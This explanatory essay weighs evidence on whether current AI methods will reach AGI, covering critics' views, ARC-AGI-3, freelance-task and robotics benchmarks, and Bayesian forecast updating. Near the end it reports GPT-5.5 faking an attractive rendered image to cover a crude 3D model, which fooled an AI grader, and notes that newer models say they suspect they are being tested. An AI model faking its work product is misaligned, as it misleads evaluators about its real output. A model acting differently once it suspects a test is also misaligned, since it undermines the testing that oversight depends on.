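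*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. People often cite it to support scaling LLMs, but Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs are a dead end. He thinks they imitate what people write instead of pursuing goals and learning from the results of their own actions. He has nonetheless put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040.

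François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a model that had memorised thousands of solutions could score well on tests without being very intelligent. In August 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate for AGI from ten years to five because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI agents cannot keep what they learn and are poor at using computers, but he expects researchers to solve these problems.

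Four of these five critics have therefore given dates or probabilities that make AGI by 2051 at least as likely as not. Their doubts are much more about current methods than about whether AGI will be achieved.

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was not about when AGI would arrive, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect it by 2035 if she expected someone to find a better method soon.

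What counts as a "current approach" also changes. Reasoning models had been public for only six months when AAAI published its results. Today's systems keep notes, write their own software tools and direct hundreds of copies of themselves. If a descendant of these systems became AGI, believers in LLMs would say that LLMs had been enough, and critics could say that developers had added the missing parts. Predictions about particular abilities are easier to check than predictions about whether current approaches will lead to AGI.

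### Learning an unfamiliar task

Chollet's test of this ability, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. A skeptic would expect an LLM to need far more moves than a person, because the LLM cannot use remembered solutions.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score depends greatly on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

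| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning makes little difference. The same model can clearly work out the rules, so what Astra lacks under the standard harness seems to be mainly continuity between moves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which also allow a fair comparison between companies. But the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing AI with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move.

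With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. "Typical" here means the median among players who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. ARC Prize had expected the gap in efficiency between people and AI to remain, but now says it was wrong about the leading models.

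Astra's methods also complicate the critics' positions. It wrote notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models, though LeCun thinks LLMs are the wrong way to get world models. In a separate experiment where Astra could run programs, it began one game by writing a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Marcus could reasonably call this the mixture of neural networks and symbols that he has long recommended.

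The games are still much simpler than most jobs. Their rules are fixed, the same move always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model is AGI. A harder test would be a new type of game with changing rules or no set goal, given to models before developers had time to train for it.

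### Remembering what a job teaches

Developers normally fix an LLM's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before they release it. After that, it can retain what it learns from a customer only as text it can reread, such as a conversation or a file of notes. Karpathy and Sutton regard this as a basic defect. A new bookkeeper, by contrast, gradually learns which suppliers send wrong invoices and which irregularities matter, and much of this becomes habit that she never writes down.

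People who expect AGI within 25 years think that longer memory, better notes and a new model every few months may be enough. If notes capture most of what matters, an AI system has an advantage over a human bookkeeper, because every copy of the system can read them at once.

There is little evidence on whether AI systems can keep improving over months. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper from the Center for AI Safety, scored models on ten groups of human abilities. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* gives the totals as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so that ability contributed nothing to the 30-point gain. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a better memory can help within a single game, but a game is too short to test improvement over months.

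A fairer test would put one system in a real accounts department for six months without retraining it, and count its errors each week. Doubters should expect the errors to stop falling once the system's notes contain the obvious facts, while believers should expect them to keep falling, as a new employee's do.

### Long and untidy work

LeCun has argued that an LLM's errors accumulate as it produces more text. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the work, a job of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a job of 500 steps succeeds less than 1% of the time. Critics of this argument reply that a system can find and fix its own mistakes, in which case the errors don't simply accumulate.

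Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* provides the best 2026 evidence from outside software engineering. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

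When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale, describes this as a doubling every three months. Two more doublings would take the success rate past 100%, but the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) have no upper limit and have doubled about every 2.6 months. At that rate the best system would reach a 90% success rate in roughly ten months. This estimate depends heavily on a single model, since the next best succeeds only half as often.

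Part of the rise also comes from better test conditions. At first, each system could spend at most $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The testers had also added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it had no further objections or the money ran out. These changes are a sensible way to find out what AI can do, but they make the first and latest scores hard to compare.

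The July results count against a simple version of LeCun's argument. The AI systems did about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, and perhaps slightly better. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but easily did some that take a person hours. This suggests that METR's task horizon, which is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, does not suit this kind of work. But the finding comes from few successes, since Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects and GPT-5.5 only 15.

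A high score on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the projects leave out conversations with clients, physical work and anything whose success takes months to judge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. Records from inside AI companies also suggest that reliability is improving more slowly than benchmarks indicate.

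AI models are also weak on facts. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score on a test of factual recall and made-up answers, at 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

If one missing ability were holding AI back, AI should improve quickly at some kinds of work but not at others. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in more than 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave AI's performance on job tasks. It instead found gradual improvement across nearly all the tasks. This is evidence against a missing ability, but it is weaker than it seems. The study included only text-based tasks that an LLM could attempt, so it may have left out work that depends on a missing ability.

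### Original discovery

In an interview described in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun called an LLM a system with enormous memory and retrieval that does not invent new solutions. He dismissed Dario Amodei's idea of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as nonsense.

AI results in mathematics have already contradicted most forecasters' expectations, and companies now claim similar results in other fields. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*. On the day Anthropic released the model, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computing. The startup used an unreleased Anthropic model within its own system.

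Fable 5.2 also formalised Fermat's Last Theorem by translating a known proof into a form that a computer can check. This is useful but not a discovery. If specialists confirm the physics results and the new proof, those would be discoveries, and LeCun's claim as he put it would be hard to defend.

In all these cases, people had already stated the problem and could recognise a correct solution. Doubters could still argue, more narrowly, that choosing a question nobody has asked, or inventing a concept that changes a field, may need a different ability. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation but has not yet produced a benchmark for it. For now, the clearest evidence would be specialists adopting an AI system's idea in their own work, which takes years to observe.

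### Physical work

LeCun argues for world models by comparing an LLM with a small child. As Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports it, a typical LLM learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, totaling about 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send 2 megabytes a second to her brain, she has received roughly 100 terabytes, nearly all of it about the physical world.

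The comparison shows how much text leaves out, but it is a weaker argument against present methods. A child's view changes little from one second to the next, so much of her data is repetitive. Developers can also train models on video and robots' movements without abandoning the methods they use for language.

LeCun's view implies that a model built mainly on language should be poor at controlling a robot. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The company also says the model beat most systems designed specifically for robots and can do some tasks it was not explicitly trained for. Anthropic's Alex Albert said "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", as quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

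Anthropic ran the RoboDojo tests itself, and a simulator leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts a day would still fail on 40 of them, and sorting parts on a production line is much more predictable than nursing or repairing old houses.

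Slow progress in robotics would delay AGI only under definitions that include physical work, such as high-level machine intelligence.

### How far a result should move a forecast

A forecaster can avoid explaining away every result by deciding in advance what would change her mind. For the five abilities, she might choose the following:

| Ability | Would count against doubters | Would count against believers |
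|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | A model solves most of a new, open-ended game test within a month of its release, using the standard harness | Scores start near zero on every new type of game and rise only after developers train for it |
| Lasting learning | Errors in one job keep falling for six months without retraining | Errors stop falling after a few weeks, while new employees keep improving |
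| Long and untidy work | AI succeeds on 90% of newly collected freelance projects by the end of 2027 | The best score stays near 50% for two years while training budgets keep growing |
| Original discovery | Specialists adopt a concept that AI originated | Specialists reject the claimed discoveries, or all the confirmed ones come from fields where a program can check the answer |
| Physical work | One system does ordinary housework in homes it has never seen | Models master the simulators but keep failing with real robots |

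The effect of a result on a forecast depends on how much more likely the result is under one view than under the other. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving a 50% chance that present methods are enough to reach AGI. If they are, she puts the chance of AGI at 40% within 5 years and 95% within 25. If they aren't, she puts it at 3% and 50%, because someone may find a better method. Her overall chances are the averages, about 22% and 73%.

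She then sees a result that is three times as likely if present methods suffice as if they don't. Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so she now puts the chance that they suffice at 75%. Her 5-year chance becomes 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 3%, or about 31%, and her 25-year chance becomes about 84%.

| What she has seen | Present methods suffice | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 22% | 73% |
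| One result favouring present methods 3 to 1 | 75% | 31% | 84% |
| Two such results, independent of each other | 90% | 36% | 91% |
| One result against them, 3 to 1 | 25% | 12% | 61% |

Suppose she thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing the freelance test in the earlier table if present methods suffice, and a 20% chance if they don't. A pass would then favour the view that present methods suffice by 3 to 1. A failure, with chances of 40% and 80%, would count against that view by 2 to 1 and lower her forecasts to about 15% and 65%. If a pass would raise her forecast, a failure has to lower it, so it would be inconsistent to treat a pass as proof and a failure as only a delay.

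If she were certain that present methods fail, she would still put the chance of AGI within 25 years at 50%, but her 5-year estimate would drop to 3%. The 50% deserves as much argument as the test results because it depends on how quickly researchers would find a replacement. Judging by their own dates, Chollet and Karpathy would probably put it higher. A forecaster who expected the search to take most of the century might put it at 15%. This forecaster would start at 55% for the 25-year window, and the same favourable result would raise her estimate to 75%.

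Two results count as separate evidence only if one could have occurred without the other. Better memory and more trial-and-error training probably contributed to both Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 and Fable 5.2's success on freelance projects. If the forecaster already knows the first result, and the second is then only 1.5 times as likely on one view as on the other, her probability of AGI within 25 years rises from 84% to 87% instead of 91%.

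### Results that should hardly count

With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is now as uninformative as the MMLU exam. Astra scores above 96% at every level of effort, so the next model almost certainly will too, whether or not present methods lead to AGI. Scores with the standard harness still have room to improve.

Comparisons across different test conditions can mislead even when every figure is correct. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise from Sol's 7.8%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*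 (2026) had already described how much retaining a model's reasoning and compressing its history could raise its score without any change to the model.

Automated grading has a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until its grades matched those of human evaluators on older models. On newer models its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so its scores may show which model is better, but they would greatly exaggerate how close AI is to replacing people.

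Company announcements are weak evidence mainly because companies choose what to announce. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 built a working operating system in eight days by directing more than 1,000 copies of itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The claim may well be true, but outsiders don't know how many similar projects failed. A company preparing to sell shares would almost always have something impressive to announce, whether or not present methods suffice for AGI. If the chance of such an announcement is 95% when they suffice and 90% when they don't, the announcement should raise the 25-year forecast by about half a percentage point.

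Tests may also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 say they suspect they are being tested more often than its other recent models do, which makes it harder to predict their behaviour in ordinary use.

Critics' statements also warrant some skepticism. LeCun's startup depends on investors believing that LLMs are a dead end, and he would probably repeat that view whether LLMs progressed quickly or slowly. If one of his world models could control a robot to do something no LLM can do, that would be much better evidence for his position than another interview.
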